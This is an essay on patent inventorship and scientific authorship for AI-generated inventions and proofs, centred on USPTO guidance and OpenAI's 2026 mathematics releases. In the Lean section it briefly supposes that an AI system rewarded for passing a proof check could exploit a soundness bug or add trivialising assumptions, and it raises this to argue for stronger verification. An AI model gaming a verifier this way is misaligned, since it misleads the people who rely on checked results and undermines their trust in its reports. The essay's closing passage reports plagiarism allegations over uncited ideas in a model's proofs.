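Under US law, the inventor is whoever conceived the invention. In *Burroughs Wellcome v. Barr* (1994), the Federal Circuit said that conception requires a specific solution, and that a goal or a research plan is not enough. The idea must be clear enough that a person of ordinary skill could make it work without extensive research or experimentation. Someone who only makes another person's idea work, a step lawyers call reduction to practice, is not an inventor.

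The case concerned the AIDS drug AZT. Scientists at Burroughs Wellcome had decided to use the compound against HIV, and government scientists then tested it on infected human cells. The court held that the company's scientists had conceived most of the inventions in dispute before those tests, although they did not yet know whether the drug would work.

In unpredictable fields such as chemistry and biology, however, an inventor sometimes has no definite idea until an experiment succeeds. Courts then treat conception and reduction to practice as simultaneous. In *Hitzeman v. Rutter* (2001), a researcher had hoped that genetically altered yeast would produce particles of a certain size. The Federal Circuit held that this hope did not amount to conception, because he had no reasonable expectation that the yeast would produce them.

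Courts also do not count an accidental creation as a conception if nobody recognized it. This matters for automated research because an AI agent can make and test a compound, and store the result in a file, before any person knows the compound exists.

### The February 2024 guidance

The USPTO first tried to apply these rules to AI in its *Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2024). It borrowed a test from *Pannu v. Iolab* (1998), a dispute over who had invented an artificial lens for the eye. Courts use the Pannu factors to decide whether a person who worked with others is a joint inventor. The person must:

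1. contribute significantly to the conception of the invention (or to its reduction to practice, where the two happen together);
2. make a contribution that is not insignificant in quality when measured against the whole invention;
3. do more than explain well-known ideas or the state of the art to the real inventors.

A person who fails any one of these does not qualify as an inventor. The USPTO reasoned that a person who works alone with an AI system should meet the same standard. In effect, examiners were to ask, for each claim, whether the person would have been a joint inventor if the AI system had been a human colleague. A claim is a numbered statement in a patent of what the owner may stop others from doing.

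The USPTO also explained which contributions could make someone an inventor. Posing a problem to an AI system is not enough, but writing a prompt to draw out a particular solution may be. Recognizing that an output is useful is not necessarily enough either, particularly if its usefulness would be apparent to anyone with ordinary skill. Someone who adds something significant to the output or carries out a successful experiment with it may be an inventor. A person who builds or trains an AI system to solve a specific problem can also qualify, but a person who merely owns or oversees one cannot.

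For part of its guidance, the USPTO relied on *Dana-Farber v. Ono* (2020), about a cancer treatment that works by blocking the interaction between two proteins. One scientist had used an automated database search to find a protein sequence, then shown by experiment that several kinds of tumor carry the protein. The Federal Circuit held that he was a joint inventor of the treatment even though he had not thought of it himself. He had decided what to search for and worked out what the result meant.

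### The November 2025 guidance

The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) withdrew the agency's earlier guidance. The Pannu factors determine which of several people are joint inventors. An AI system is not a person, so a scientist working alone with one has no joint inventor, and the factors don't apply. Examiners ask only whether the scientist conceived the invention under the ordinary standard. If several people took part, examiners apply the Pannu factors among the people and ignore the AI system.

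The USPTO classes AI systems with laboratory equipment, software and research databases. It says they may "provide services and generate ideas" but remain the inventor's tools. The agency cites the Supreme Court's 1853 decision on the telegraph, in which Samuel Morse kept his rights as the inventor even though he had obtained information from scientists and books.

Taken literally, the 2025 approach sets a higher standard than the 2024 one, though it is easier on applicants in one respect, since nobody has to measure a scientist's contribution against a machine's. Under the 2024 approach, a scientist could qualify as an inventor by contributing a significant part of the idea, even if an AI system had supplied the rest. Under the 2025 approach, a scientist with no human co-inventor needs to have had the whole idea, including every feature in the claim. Two people can combine their parts into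 a complete conception, but a person working with an AI system may not have one, because the system's part doesn't count.

Whether the gap matters depends on how a person can come to have an idea. Morse learned things from other people and then thought of the telegraph. A scientist who reads the complete invention in an agent's report also has a definite idea of it, and a lawyer could argue that she conceived it with a tool. But courts do not treat learning of and appreciating somebody else's invention as conception. In *Solvay v. Honeywell* (2010), the Federal Circuit applied that rule to engineers who had taken over another team's process. An agent isn't "somebody else" in law, so the case does not settle the matter. However, the USPTO repeats a similar rule for plant patents in its 2025 guidance, where an inventor must have helped to create the plant, not just noticed that it was unusual.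 That makes it hard to believe that reading a report is enough for conception.

### A worked example: one compound out of 200,000

Suppose a scientist at a drug company asks an AI agent to find a compound that kills a drug-resistant fungus without harming human cells. The agent lists 200,000 possible compounds that nobody has made, ranks them, and has a robotic laboratory make and test the top 300. It reports that one works and also dissolves the protective film that the fungus forms on medical devices, which no similar compound does.

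A patentable invention must not be obvious, and the unexpected property is good evidence that this one isn't. But it also weakens the patent, because the more surprising a result is, the less plausible it is that the scientist had it in mind beforehand.

If the scientist only stated the goal, nobody was the inventor under the 2024 guidance. She presented a problem and recognized an answer whose value was apparent from the agent's report. No other person contributed, so the company could not fix this by naming someone else and would have to cancel the claim. The result is probably the same under the 2025 guidance, because stating a goal is not conception. The company's lawyers could point out that chemists have long patented compounds they found by robotic screening, but in an ordinary screening project the chemists chose the compounds and the test and interpreted the results, all of which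 the agent did here.

The answer changes if the scientist contributes more. In the table, each row is a separate version of the story.

| What the scientist did | February 2024 guidance | November 2025 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Stated the goal | Not an inventor | Probably not an inventor |
| Told the agent which fungal protein to block and what shape of molecule should fit it | Probably the inventor | The inventor only if finding the compound was then routine |
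| Trained the agent for this problem, on data she had selected | Possibly the inventor | Probably not an inventor |
| Noticed the effect on the film in raw data, where the agent had missed it, and confirmed it by experiment | Probably the inventor of the use against the film | Probably the same |
| Altered the agent's compound so that it stays stable in the body | The inventor of the altered compound | The same |

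The guidance matters most for the cases in the second and third rows. A scientist who specifies the protein and the shape has done much of the intellectual work, and in 2024 the USPTO gave credit for a prompt that elicits a particular solution. But if thousands of molecules fit her description and only experiments could show which worked, she did not have a settled idea of this particular molecule. She might do better to claim the general method of blocking that protein, which she did conceive.

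In the fourth row, the law on unpredictable fields helps her, because conception was complete only when the experiment succeeded and she saw what the result meant. The USPTO did not mention this doctrine in 2025, but it comes from court decisions, so the change in guidance did not remove it. In the last row, her position is safe as long as the company does not also claim the agent's original compound.

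The USPTO published a similar example in 2024 about a compound for treating cancer. WilmerHale (2024) concluded from it that people who use AI can be inventors if they contribute significantly to the invention and recognize and appreciate it.

### The office takes the applicant's word

In practice, an examiner would probably never look at the table. The company would name the scientist as the inventor, and the USPTO has presumed under both versions of the guidance that the people named on the form are the real inventors.

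British practice is the same. In the Supreme Court, Lord Kitchin asked what would have happened if Thaler had named himself at the start, and the patent office's lawyer replied that the office would have done nothing. It does not ask whether the named person was really the inventor or even check that the person exists. Thaler later complained that he was worse off for having been open about the machine, and the High Court judge thought it "no doubt correct" that a less open applicant would have met no objection.

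The judge suggested that Britain might consider making applicants identify AI-generated inventions, as he believed the USPTO had done, but this overstated the American rule. In 2024 the USPTO reminded applicants of their duty to disclose facts that cast doubt on a patent, which could include evidence that an AI system had made a named inventor's contribution. It told patent lawyers they could ask clients whether and how they had used AI, and told examiners they could demand information if they had reasonable grounds for doubt. But it said applicants would rarely need to submit anything about inventorship. The 2025 guidance does not mention these duties, although the regulations behind them still apply.

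The one safeguard is a statement that each named inventor must sign, saying they believe they are an original inventor. Deliberately lying in it is a crime, but many scientists would not be lying, because the government has told them that an AI agent is a tool like a database. A scientist who gave an agent its task can therefore sincerely believe that she invented what it found.

If the company sues a competitor, the competitor can argue that no human conceived the invention and demand the agent's logs to prove it. Those logs may be much better evidence than a laboratory notebook, because they show what the scientist typed and what the agent proposed. 商傳媒's *AI時代發明權歸屬陷挑戰 美專利局新指導法院不買單* (2026) summarizes a warning by the law firm Nixon Peabody that defendants may often use this argument. The USPTO's guidance does not bind judges, and none has yet ruled on its 2025 approach. Nixon Peabody also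 infers from the recent case *Fortress Iron v. Digger Specialties* that a single claim without a human inventor could invalidate the whole patent. In the worked example, a company that claimed both the agent's compound and the scientist's improved version in one patent might lose both.

The law firm Nixon Peabody advises companies to make sure every claim has a human inventor and to keep specific prompts as evidence. A prompt that supplies genetic data from patients with a particular cancer and asks for genes meeting stated conditions would help show human inventorship, but one that asks for any possible treatment in all available cancer data would not, unless a person then did creative selection or testing. *Valuing What the Machine Helped Build* (Atamewan, 2026) argues that buyers and investors should treat doubt about who made an invention as a separate risk and pay less for the patent.

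This check applies only to patents that someone thinks are worth challenging. Few patents go to trial, and an untested patent can still earn license fees or deter competitors. Nobody knows how many AI-made inventions already list a human as the inventor, because patent offices do not ask.

### The proposal to stop tracing ideas

Mukherjee and Chang propose to solve the problem by changing the test, using a principle they call functional equivalence. Applying it to patents would need new legislation. Examiners would decide whether an invention is new, useful and non-obvious without asking whose idea it was. The inventor would be the person who orchestrated the AI system's work, verified the result and reduced it to practice, even if the AI system supplied the decisive idea. Applicants would have to disclose that AI played a material part and explain how to reproduce the result, so a "black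 box" that works would not be enough.

Mukherjee and Chang make the same argument about inventions as about research reports written with an agent. Suppose three chemists spend a month giving feedback to an agent, which then proposes an excellent molecule. If nobody can tell the chemists' hints from the agent's own search, any rule based on shares of the credit would need a measure that does not exist. Mukherjee and Chang also reject having one rule for traceable inventions and another for the rest, because the parties would fight over which rule applied, and similar projects would get different results depending on how easily the origin of their ideas could be traced.

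Their diagnosis is convincing for the three chemists, but patent law already covers that case. Courts presume an issued patent is valid, and a challenger needs clear and convincing evidence to overturn it. If nobody can tell whose idea the molecule was, the challenger loses and the chemists keep their patent. Morse's case also shows that conception doesn't require an inventor to think of every ingredient alone.

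The proposal makes more difference when an idea's origin is clear. In the simplest version of the fungus example, the log shows that the scientist set a goal and the agent did everything else. Mukherjee and Chang's rule is meant to cover such cases, since they say it would resolve the DABUS dispute. But the difficulty of tracing ideas cannot justify ignoring a clear origin. Justifying the rule in these cases would take a separate argument that society is better off granting the patent.

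The new test would also be hard to apply, because somebody would have to decide how much direction counts as orchestration. Mukherjee and Chang object to the same kind of line-drawing in the present law. Reduction to practice does not identify a particular person either, because, as they acknowledge, an AI system connected to robots can make and test a compound itself. If the scientist must do the laboratory work, the one in the fungus example would not qualify, but if approving the agent's plan is enough, almost any user would.

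Mukherjee and Chang also worry that, if AI makes some kinds of invention cheap and predictable, their rule might encourage companies to pile up patents on whatever AI systems find easily, at the expense of more fundamental research.

### Abbott's case for AI inventors

Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey and Thaler's lawyer in Britain and the United States, makes the separate argument Mukherjee and Chang need. After the UK Supreme Court's ruling, he called on Parliament to protect AI-generated inventions and make Britain an attractive place to use AI in research, according to Law360's *AI Can't Be Patent Inventor, Top UK Court Rules*. He also predicted that courts would find it increasingly difficult to decide how much a person must contribute to an invention.

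In the American case, he and Thaler argued that patents on AI-generated inventions would encourage innovation and public disclosure. As in Thaler's copyright case, the incentive would go to the machine's owner, who would also own the patent. Applicants would also no longer gain by keeping quiet about AI, because they could name the machine as inventor and still get the patent. A company that cannot get a patent has more reason to keep the invention secret.

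The Federal Circuit called these policy arguments speculative and said that the text of the Act settled the matter. That is a good reason for a court to reject them, but not for Congress. In 2024 the USPTO argued on policy grounds that patents exist to reward human ingenuity and should not restrict the use of things that took no human ingenuity to create. Abbott could fairly answer that the public cares whether a new drug exists, however little ingenuity its discovery took.

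A better reply is that if an agent can find a compound cheaply, the discovery itself needs little reward. A patent lets its owner charge high prices for years, and the public accepts this because it might otherwise not get the invention. Drugs are the hardest case for this reply, because clinical trials cost far more than the discovery and a company may not pay for them if competitors can copy the result. The spending on trials then needs protection, and drug regulators already provide some by delaying generic copies for a fixed period. In the United States this is normally five years for a new active ingredient, whether a person or a machine discovered it. Congress could lengthen that period without recognizing machines as inventors.

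This reply is much weaker for inventions that have no regulator and still cost a lot to develop, such as new battery materials. A better safeguard there against a flood of easily obtained patents may be the requirement that an invention not be obvious. Examiners compare an invention with what a person of ordinary skill in the field could easily have produced. If ordinary chemists now use agents that can search 200,000 compounds, many of the compounds those searches find should count as obvious, whether the named inventor is a human or a machine.

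## Scientific authorship: the mathematics papers signed "OpenAI"

A patent office takes the applicant's word on who invented something, and the question rarely comes up again. Scientists rely on the names on a paper much more often, and so do universities when they hire. In May 2026 OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, published the solution to a famous mathematical problem and listed itself as the only author.

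### The unit distance paper

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give n − 1 pairs, a square grid gives about 2n, and a suitably scaled grid gives slightly more. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, and for almost 80 years most mathematicians believed him. On May 20, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that an unreleased model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014.

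OpenAI's researchers were testing the model on a collection of Erdős's problems when it produced the proof. According to the company, the model found the main idea on its own, in the distant field of algebraic number theory. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that the researchers checked the proof and asked outside mathematicians, including Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, to check it too. Outside mathematicians also wrote a companion paper that explains the argument and its background.

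The computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes how OpenAI defended its author line in his blog post *Authorship in the AI Age* (Computational Complexity, 2026). His co-blogger had named the OpenAI researchers who prompted the model and checked the proof. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the whole company had achieved the result and that it was wrong to single out the people who worked on the final stage. Fortnow agreed in this case. One reader called the decision to sign as "OpenAI" marketing ahead of the company's stock-market listing. Another pointed out that, according to the paper, an AI system had written even the prompt.

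Bubeck has a point about credit, because the people who ran the test probably contributed less to the proof than the people who built the model. That explains why OpenAI did not list three or four names, but not why it did not list hundreds. A reader who doubts a step also needs somebody to write to. The companion paper met that need in May, because its authors had worked through the argument and signed an explanation of it.

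### What journals require

The best-known definition of an author comes from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE). An author must meet all four of its conditions:

1. contribute substantially to the idea or design of the work, or to obtaining, analyzing or interpreting the data;
2. draft the paper or revise it critically for important intellectual content;
3. approve the final version;
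4. agree to be accountable for the whole work, which includes making sure that somebody investigates and resolves any question about its accuracy or integrity.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) has said since 2023 that a chatbot cannot be an author and that authors must disclose their use of AI. In January 2026 it added a separate section on AI to its recommendations, covering authors, reviewers and the responsibilities of editors (ICMJE, 2026). The committee's list of changes does not mention its four conditions for authorship.

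Most publishers follow the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), a body that advises journals. COPE excludes AI tools as authors because they cannot take responsibility for a paper and because, as they are not legal entities, they cannot declare conflicts of interest or manage copyright and licenses. Neither reason rules out a company, since OpenAI can declare its interests, sign a license and appear in court. However, on the Copyright Office's view that prompts alone do not make someone an author, nobody owns the copyright in a proof text that a model wrote, so OpenAI could license only what its staff had added.

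The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes many of the leading journals in computer science, does not allow a company to be an author. The mathematician Michael Harris reproduces its criteria in the Silicon Reckoner post *Quick clarification on authorship*. Every author must be "an identifiable human being", have made a substantial intellectual contribution, and take full responsibility for the content. The ACM does not currently accept collective authors, and it treats "gift authorship", listing someone who did not earn it, as a violation. Harris concludes that OpenAI will have to name people if it wants to publish in ACM journals.

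Mathematicians set out their own position two weeks after the unit distance paper. In the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*, Alper, Barany and colleagues (2026) wrote that credit and responsibility belong to human beings and that authors should not assign either to automated systems. Under the declaration, human authors alone are responsible for the correctness of the arguments and for citing earlier work. They should disclose the tools they used and say where they cannot trace an idea to its source. The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration, and more than 2,600 people have signed it.

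The ICMJE and ACM criteria require each author to have both contributed to the work and accepted responsibility for it. A researcher at OpenAI could read a proof, rewrite it, approve it and promise to answer for it, and still not have contributed to finding it. If nobody contributed enough, nobody can be an author, just as nobody can be named as the inventor of a drug compound that no human invented. Naming somebody anyway is gift authorship.

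An editor who read the ICMJE's first condition generously could still accept human authors, since it includes the design of the work and the interpretation of data. A doctor who plans a trial and interprets the results is an author even if a contractor did all the measuring. Similarly, the people who chose the problems, set up the test and checked the proof might qualify. The analogy is weaker here because the proof is most of the work in mathematics, and Erdős had already posed the problem.

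### Credit and answerability

Journals have rarely needed to separate credit for a paper from responsibility for it, because the people who did the work could also explain it.

In August 2026, OpenAI published ten more results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The company said its system had generated the mathematical arguments and its staff had helped prepare the manuscripts and the computer-checkable proofs. It took responsibility for their correctness, but said that "claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by an AI system" would misrepresent the system's contribution. One of the declaration's authors told Harris that it was clever and "extremely political" of OpenAI to accept all the responsibility and none of the credit.

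Harris thinks requiring human authors is a political choice about how to organize research, not a consequence of what the word "author" means. A reader of his blog gave the best argument for that choice. The reader argued that holding someone accountable only works if it affects them, and it doesn't affect a program on a server. On this argument, credit should go to whoever will also take the blame, so a company that wants credit for its model's successes should accept liability for the model's failures. Another reader proposed listing the AI system as a co-author while a person answers for the whole paper.

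OpenAI's position on credit seems more honest than having a mathematician sign the unit distance proof as its discoverer, which would mislead hiring committees that read the paper. The Leiden Declaration is right that a model's proof depends on the work of generations of mathematicians. Citations are the usual way to recognize such work, but they may do it less well in future. David Bachman, in his blog post *The Leiden Declaration*, points out that mathematicians cite the results they use directly and not the results behind those. If AI systems produce most new theorems and later papers cite those, the human work will be more and more steps removed from new papers, even if every citation is correct.

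OpenAI's position is weaker on accountability. A mathematician who publishes a false proof faces the consequences personally and can usually explain her reasoning. A company can correct a paper even if nobody there understands it. OpenAI could name the people who do understand its papers. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues credit 31 people with a computer-checked proof of 43.1 million lines. The company Axiom gave AI agents a plan for the proof. The list marks who contributed mathematics, who contributed engineering and who led the project, so readers would not assume that the 31 people wrote every line themselves.

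### Fortnow's test cases

Fortnow tests the rules on invented cases. In one, a researcher writes a paper by email with a student, and each does half the work. The researcher then discovers the student was mostly pasting the emails into ChatGPT and sending back the replies. Fortnow would take the student off the paper, though he finds it strange to call the result a single-author paper.

Removing the student settles the question of credit but leaves his half unverified. The researcher had assumed that he had understood and checked it, but nobody had. To meet the ICMJE's fourth condition, she now has to verify all of it herself, which could take longer than writing it would have.

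In another case, someone outside OpenAI solves an open problem with a single prompt to a model the company has released. Fortnow thinks this person is the author and need only disclose what the model did, because a released model is a tool. But the model does the same share of the thinking as it did inside the company. Releasing it changes who decides to publish, and so who should answer for the paper, but does not make the outsider's prompt a greater intellectual contribution than Bubeck's colleagues made.

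Fortnow also imagines an AI mathematician that takes no prompts, reads papers and occasionally writes one. He would name its builder as the author. He leaves open who the author should be if someone tells an ordinary AI agent to prove theorems. Under the ICMJE's conditions, neither the builder nor the person giving the instruction is an author merely for starting the machine. Either could come close to qualifying by reading each paper, checking it and taking responsibility for it. One person can do this for a few papers a year, but hardly for hundreds.

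Fortnow thinks the actual unit distance paper should follow the example of the ATLAS collaboration, whose physicists helped confirm that the Higgs boson exists. Their paper has "ATLAS Collaboration" on the author line and nearly 3,000 names at the end. He thinks OpenAI should likewise list everyone who worked on the model and name one of them to handle legal matters. That would share credit fairly, because both groups built an instrument that made a discovery possible. It would be less useful to a reader with a question about the paper. Between them, the ATLAS physicists can explain every part of the detector and every step of the analysis. The engineers who trained OpenAI's model can explain how they trained it, but that doesn't help a reader who doubts a step in algebraic number theory.

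### The release of October 6, 2026

Five months after the unit distance paper, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts at once, covering 372 problems. They came from the same internal model that had produced the company's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid motion in September. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI maths release*, nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. A person edited one of the papers for readability.

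OpenAI released the manuscripts in its own name, and its announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, also lists "OpenAI" as the author. The company warned that some results without a computer-checkable proof could have problems and promised to fix them quickly. It keeps every earlier version public. Earlier, after the August results, a spokesperson had responded to mathematicians who accused the company of plagiarism by saying that it took responsibility for correctness and was "meeting the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians", according to Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026).

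On October 7, a day after releasing the manuscripts, OpenAI withdrew three of them because of one sign error. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two. OpenAI also revised 14 manuscripts.

Three out of 722 is a small number, and journals often take months or years to retract a paper, so in one respect this is a good record. But the company handled its proofs much as software firms handle bugs, publishing first and fixing errors later, whereas mathematicians expect authors to check their proofs before publishing. Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom (2026), in *AI and Mathematical Research*, object to leaving verification to other scientists.

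A week before the release, a group of mathematicians hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton had published advice for AI companies. *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) says that a paper's authors should understand its argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. The group had asked mathematicians for their views and received more than 600 replies. It would prefer that companies stop testing advanced problems on private models. Because companies do test them, it proposed two sets of rules. If a mathematician fully understands a paper, that person should sign it, submit it to a journal and give talks about it, as usual. If nobody understands it yet, the company should meet a list of conditions.

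OpenAI said it had drawn on this advice. The table compares the main conditions with what it did.

| What the mathematicians asked for | What OpenAI did in October |
|---|---|
| Deposit results in a scholarly repository that no AI company controls | Used its own GitHub repository and said it was exploring alternatives hosted by the community |
| Name the model and publish its prompts, summarized reasoning, time and cost for each result | Published ten summaries of the model's reasoning and estimates of the computing used |
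| Say how many comparable problems the model failed to solve | Published the number of problems attempted |
| Provide formal proofs as far as possible and state clearly where they are missing | Provided proof code for about 45% of the papers and promised more |
| Search the literature and cite earlier sources of the ideas | Promised better citations in future releases |
| Pay for work that helps people understand the results | Promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programs |

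In the second set of rules, the mathematicians accept that a paper may, at least for a time, have no accountable author in the old sense, and they ask for documents and money instead. They still want an accountable person eventually, so the company has to pay for others to study the results. Until then, anyone who finds a gap in one of these proofs can report it to OpenAI, but there may be nobody there who can explain the argument.

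### What a check in Lean settles

The best substitute for that person is the proof code. Lean is a programming language in which a mathematician or an AI system can write a theorem and its proof in complete detail. A small program called the kernel then checks that each step follows logically from earlier ones. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check of this kind, down to the foundations of mathematics. Readers don't need to trust whoever wrote the proof, or even to read it.

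Formal checks catch errors that people miss. Axiom's project found a problem in a published argument that formed part of the classification of finite simple groups, so Axiom's proof had to use a different one. None of the three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew had Lean code. A sign error that breaks an argument would also break a complete formal version of it, so formalizing all three would very probably have exposed the mistake.

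Lean checks the theorem as written in code, and that code may not express what mathematicians mean. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), the software company noze's post on the August release, points out that a human reader has to decide whether the formal statement matches the famous conjecture.

The unit distance problem shows how easily this can go wrong. The theorem says that a single δ > 0 works for infinitely many values of n. If someone swapped two phrases in the formal version, it would say that for infinitely many values of n, some δ > 0 works. Each n could then have its own δ, and the problem would become an exercise. Nine points in a 3 × 3 grid have 12 pairs one unit apart, and 12 is about 9^1.13, so δ = 0.13 works for n = 9. Every larger square grid also has more such pairs than points, so it has its own δ, and these values shrink toward zero as the grids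 grow. Lean would correctly accept a proof of this statement, but the proof would leave Erdős's question open.

Some of OpenAI's code has a simpler shortcoming, which is that it does not state the paper's main theorem. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), from a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, reports that around 45% of the papers have Lean code. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on Mastodon, the blog counts 290 theorems with such code, and in about 38 of them the code does not state the main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960. Its Lean code proves Corollary 5.4 of the same paper, which is impressive but is not the conjecture. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily think it does.

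Lean code can also pass the check without proving the intended theorem. Lean has had at least one soundness bug, a flaw that could let the kernel accept a false proof, and an AI system rewarded for passing the check might find and exploit another. It could also add an assumption that makes the theorem trivial. Xena therefore recommends some tests before anyone relies on AI-written Lean code, and noted in November that nobody had yet applied them systematically to OpenAI's release. Partly for this reason, the Princeton group asks for a "challenge file" containing the bare statement of the theorem. A separate program compares this statement with what the code proved, so a person needs to read only the statement and its definitions. That may take an hour, while reading the proof would take months.

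Even a perfect Lean check covers only a proof's logic. Lean does not search the literature, so it cannot show whether someone proved the same theorem in 1975 or whether the key idea came from an uncited paper.

### Can a proof checker replace an accountable author?

A proof checker is better than an author for one of an author's duties, confirming that a proof is correct. A named mathematician who vouches for a long proof is giving an opinion, which is sometimes wrong. An engineer or another mathematician who only wants to use a checked theorem has little reason to care who found it, provided that the formal statement is right.

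It would therefore make sense to put a person's name on the formal statement of a theorem. Someone who has read it could certify that it matches the claim in the paper's title, and could take responsibility for that without understanding the proof. One expert might do this for dozens of theorems a month. There would still be no one to explain the argument or answer for its sources, but the name would accurately show what a person had checked. This would not help with most of OpenAI's October papers, which had no Lean code when the company released them.

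Bachman raises a harder case, a proof of 10 billion lines that a computer has verified and no human could read in a lifetime. He criticizes the declaration for not saying whether mathematicians should reject such a proof. It would be unreasonable to reject it as false, or to list an author who claims to understand it. Alfes, Nikolaus and Thom come close to this conclusion. They argue that AI lets people publish correct results without understanding them, so a published result is no longer enough to establish either authorship or competence. They want papers to state what each person contributed and is responsible for.

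### Sciences without a proof checker

Mathematics is unusual because a proof contains all the evidence for its conclusion. A biology paper reports that something happened in a laboratory, and no reader can confirm that from the text. If an AI agent has a robot test 300 compounds against a fungus, a second agent could rerun the statistics and find every number correct, but the result would still be wrong if the robot had mislabeled a tray. To catch the error, somebody has to look at the raw records or repeat the experiment.

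Medical journals already have a rule for a similar problem, because drug companies pay for many trials and own the data. Since January 2026, ICMJE has said that all authors should be able to review the data behind a study. When academics work with a company, at least one academic author should have had access to the primary data and been able to take part in the analysis. Editors may ask which authors did so. The editors wanted to protect science from sponsors, but the rule would work as well for AI-run experiments, because it gives the accountable author the definite task of examining the evidence personally, whoever or whatever collected it.

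Peer review is a weaker safeguard, because referees mostly see only the text. In 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI submitted three papers, written entirely by its AI Scientist system, to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. The organizers had agreed to the experiment and told the referees that some submissions might come from AI systems. One of the three scored high enough for acceptance, and Sakana withdrew it as planned. The same year the company Intology had a paper by its system Zochi accepted at the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, where standards are higher than at a workshop. These are very few papers, from a field where experiments run on computers, but they show that referees will not reliably stop a paper merely because no person did the research. That isn't their job, and it is hard to say what they should object to in a sound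 paper.

### Whether journals' AI rules work

Journals mostly rely on authors to say how they used AI. In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, He and Bu (2025) examined whether that works, using the AI policies of 5,114 leading journals and the abstracts of about 5.2 million papers those journals published between January 2021 and June 2025. In January 2025, about 70% of the journals had a policy. Nearly all of these policies required disclosure, and only 27 journals banned AI outright.

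No detector can reliably judge a single paper, so He and Bu estimated the share of AI-written text in large groups of papers from their wording. The share rose steeply after 2022, just as fast in journals with an AI policy as in those without. They then searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found that 76, or about 0.1%, disclosed AI use. Disclosure was slowly improving, but in early 2025 the estimated share of AI-written text was still about 40 times the share of papers that disclosed any.

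The comparison between journals is the weaker of the two findings. He and Bu did not know when each journal introduced its policy, so a journal that adopted one in late 2024 counts as having it throughout. Most of the policies also allow AI for editing, so more AI-written text doesn't mean authors broke the rules. The stronger finding is that about two-thirds of the 76 disclosures appeared in journals with a policy, which is close to the proportion of journals that have one. That is roughly what one would expect if the policies made no difference.

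He and Bu measured help with writing, and their data end before AI systems were proving many new theorems. De Bie's more recent *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026) covers the mathematics itself. It examines all 152 papers posted to a preprint server in two fields of mathematics during one week in September 2026. In 53 of them (35%), the authors reported using AI for the mathematics, and in 14 more they reported using it only for other purposes or not at all. The other 85 had no statement about AI. Most of the authors who included a statement, in 44% of the papers, did so without a journal requiring it. De Bie believes that the true share of papers using AI for the mathematics is higher than a third.

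This suggests that researchers disclose more when their colleagues expect it, and that a line in a journal's instructions may not be enough. De Bie also wrote to every paper's authors. Several promised to add a statement, and others refused to say which model they had used.

Kretschmer (2026), in *On AI Disclosures*, wants journals and conferences to require detailed disclosure of AI use, and researchers to treat it as part of the research. His own essay lists his uses of a model, including finding words he could remember only by their definitions. Springer, one of the largest publishers, has told the editors of De Bie's journal that it will require an AI statement with every new submission by the end of 2026. Such a rule would give readers a better idea of whom to credit, but they would not learn whether the person who signed the paper had checked what the model wrote unless journals asked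 for that too.

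## Research misconduct: the plagiarism charge against OpenAI's August 2026 results

A journal can correct or retract a paper that used somebody's idea without credit. American universities and funding agencies can go further if someone took the idea deliberately or recklessly, because that is research misconduct. In August 2026 a mathematician said that a proof written by one of OpenAI's models pointed to misconduct of this kind.

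### Ten results for about $2,000

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal version of Astra, its next family of models, had solved or made substantial progress on ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI's Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026), the company also published a 249-page collection of manuscripts and Lean code for all ten results, with no step left unproven.

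OpenAI estimated that the tokens (the units of text by which AI companies charge) needed to find the ten solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at the prices of its GPT-5.6 Sol model. The estimate excludes staff time. Simon Willison (2026), who took the $2,000 to be the cost of each problem, pointed out the same day that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent as much on without solving them.

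OpenAI's first announcement also claimed that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". That claim was gone from the announcement by August 4. By then several mathematicians had read the manuscripts closely, and some objected that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without proper credit.

### Miller and the sphere-packing proof

The first of the two results is about how densely equal balls can fill a space of 1,000 dimensions or more. Nobody knows the best packing in such spaces, so mathematicians prove upper limits on its density. With a method named after Henry Cohn and Noam Elkies, they can get a limit from any function with certain properties, and a better function gives a lower limit. Astra worked out exactly how strong this method becomes as the number of dimensions grows, which improved the best known limit.

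Steven Miller, a mathematician at Yeshiva University, told Scientific American that the proof depends on an argument that he and a collaborator published in 2016. On its second page, the manuscript applies the Mellin transform, a standard way of rewriting a function in terms of powers, to Cohn and Elkies's functions, and presents this as its first new idea. *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations*, a statement apparently by Miller on the university's website, says that the same step appears in Section 5 of the 2016 paper. OpenAI did not cite that paper, and the statement argues that OpenAI surely used it to train its models.

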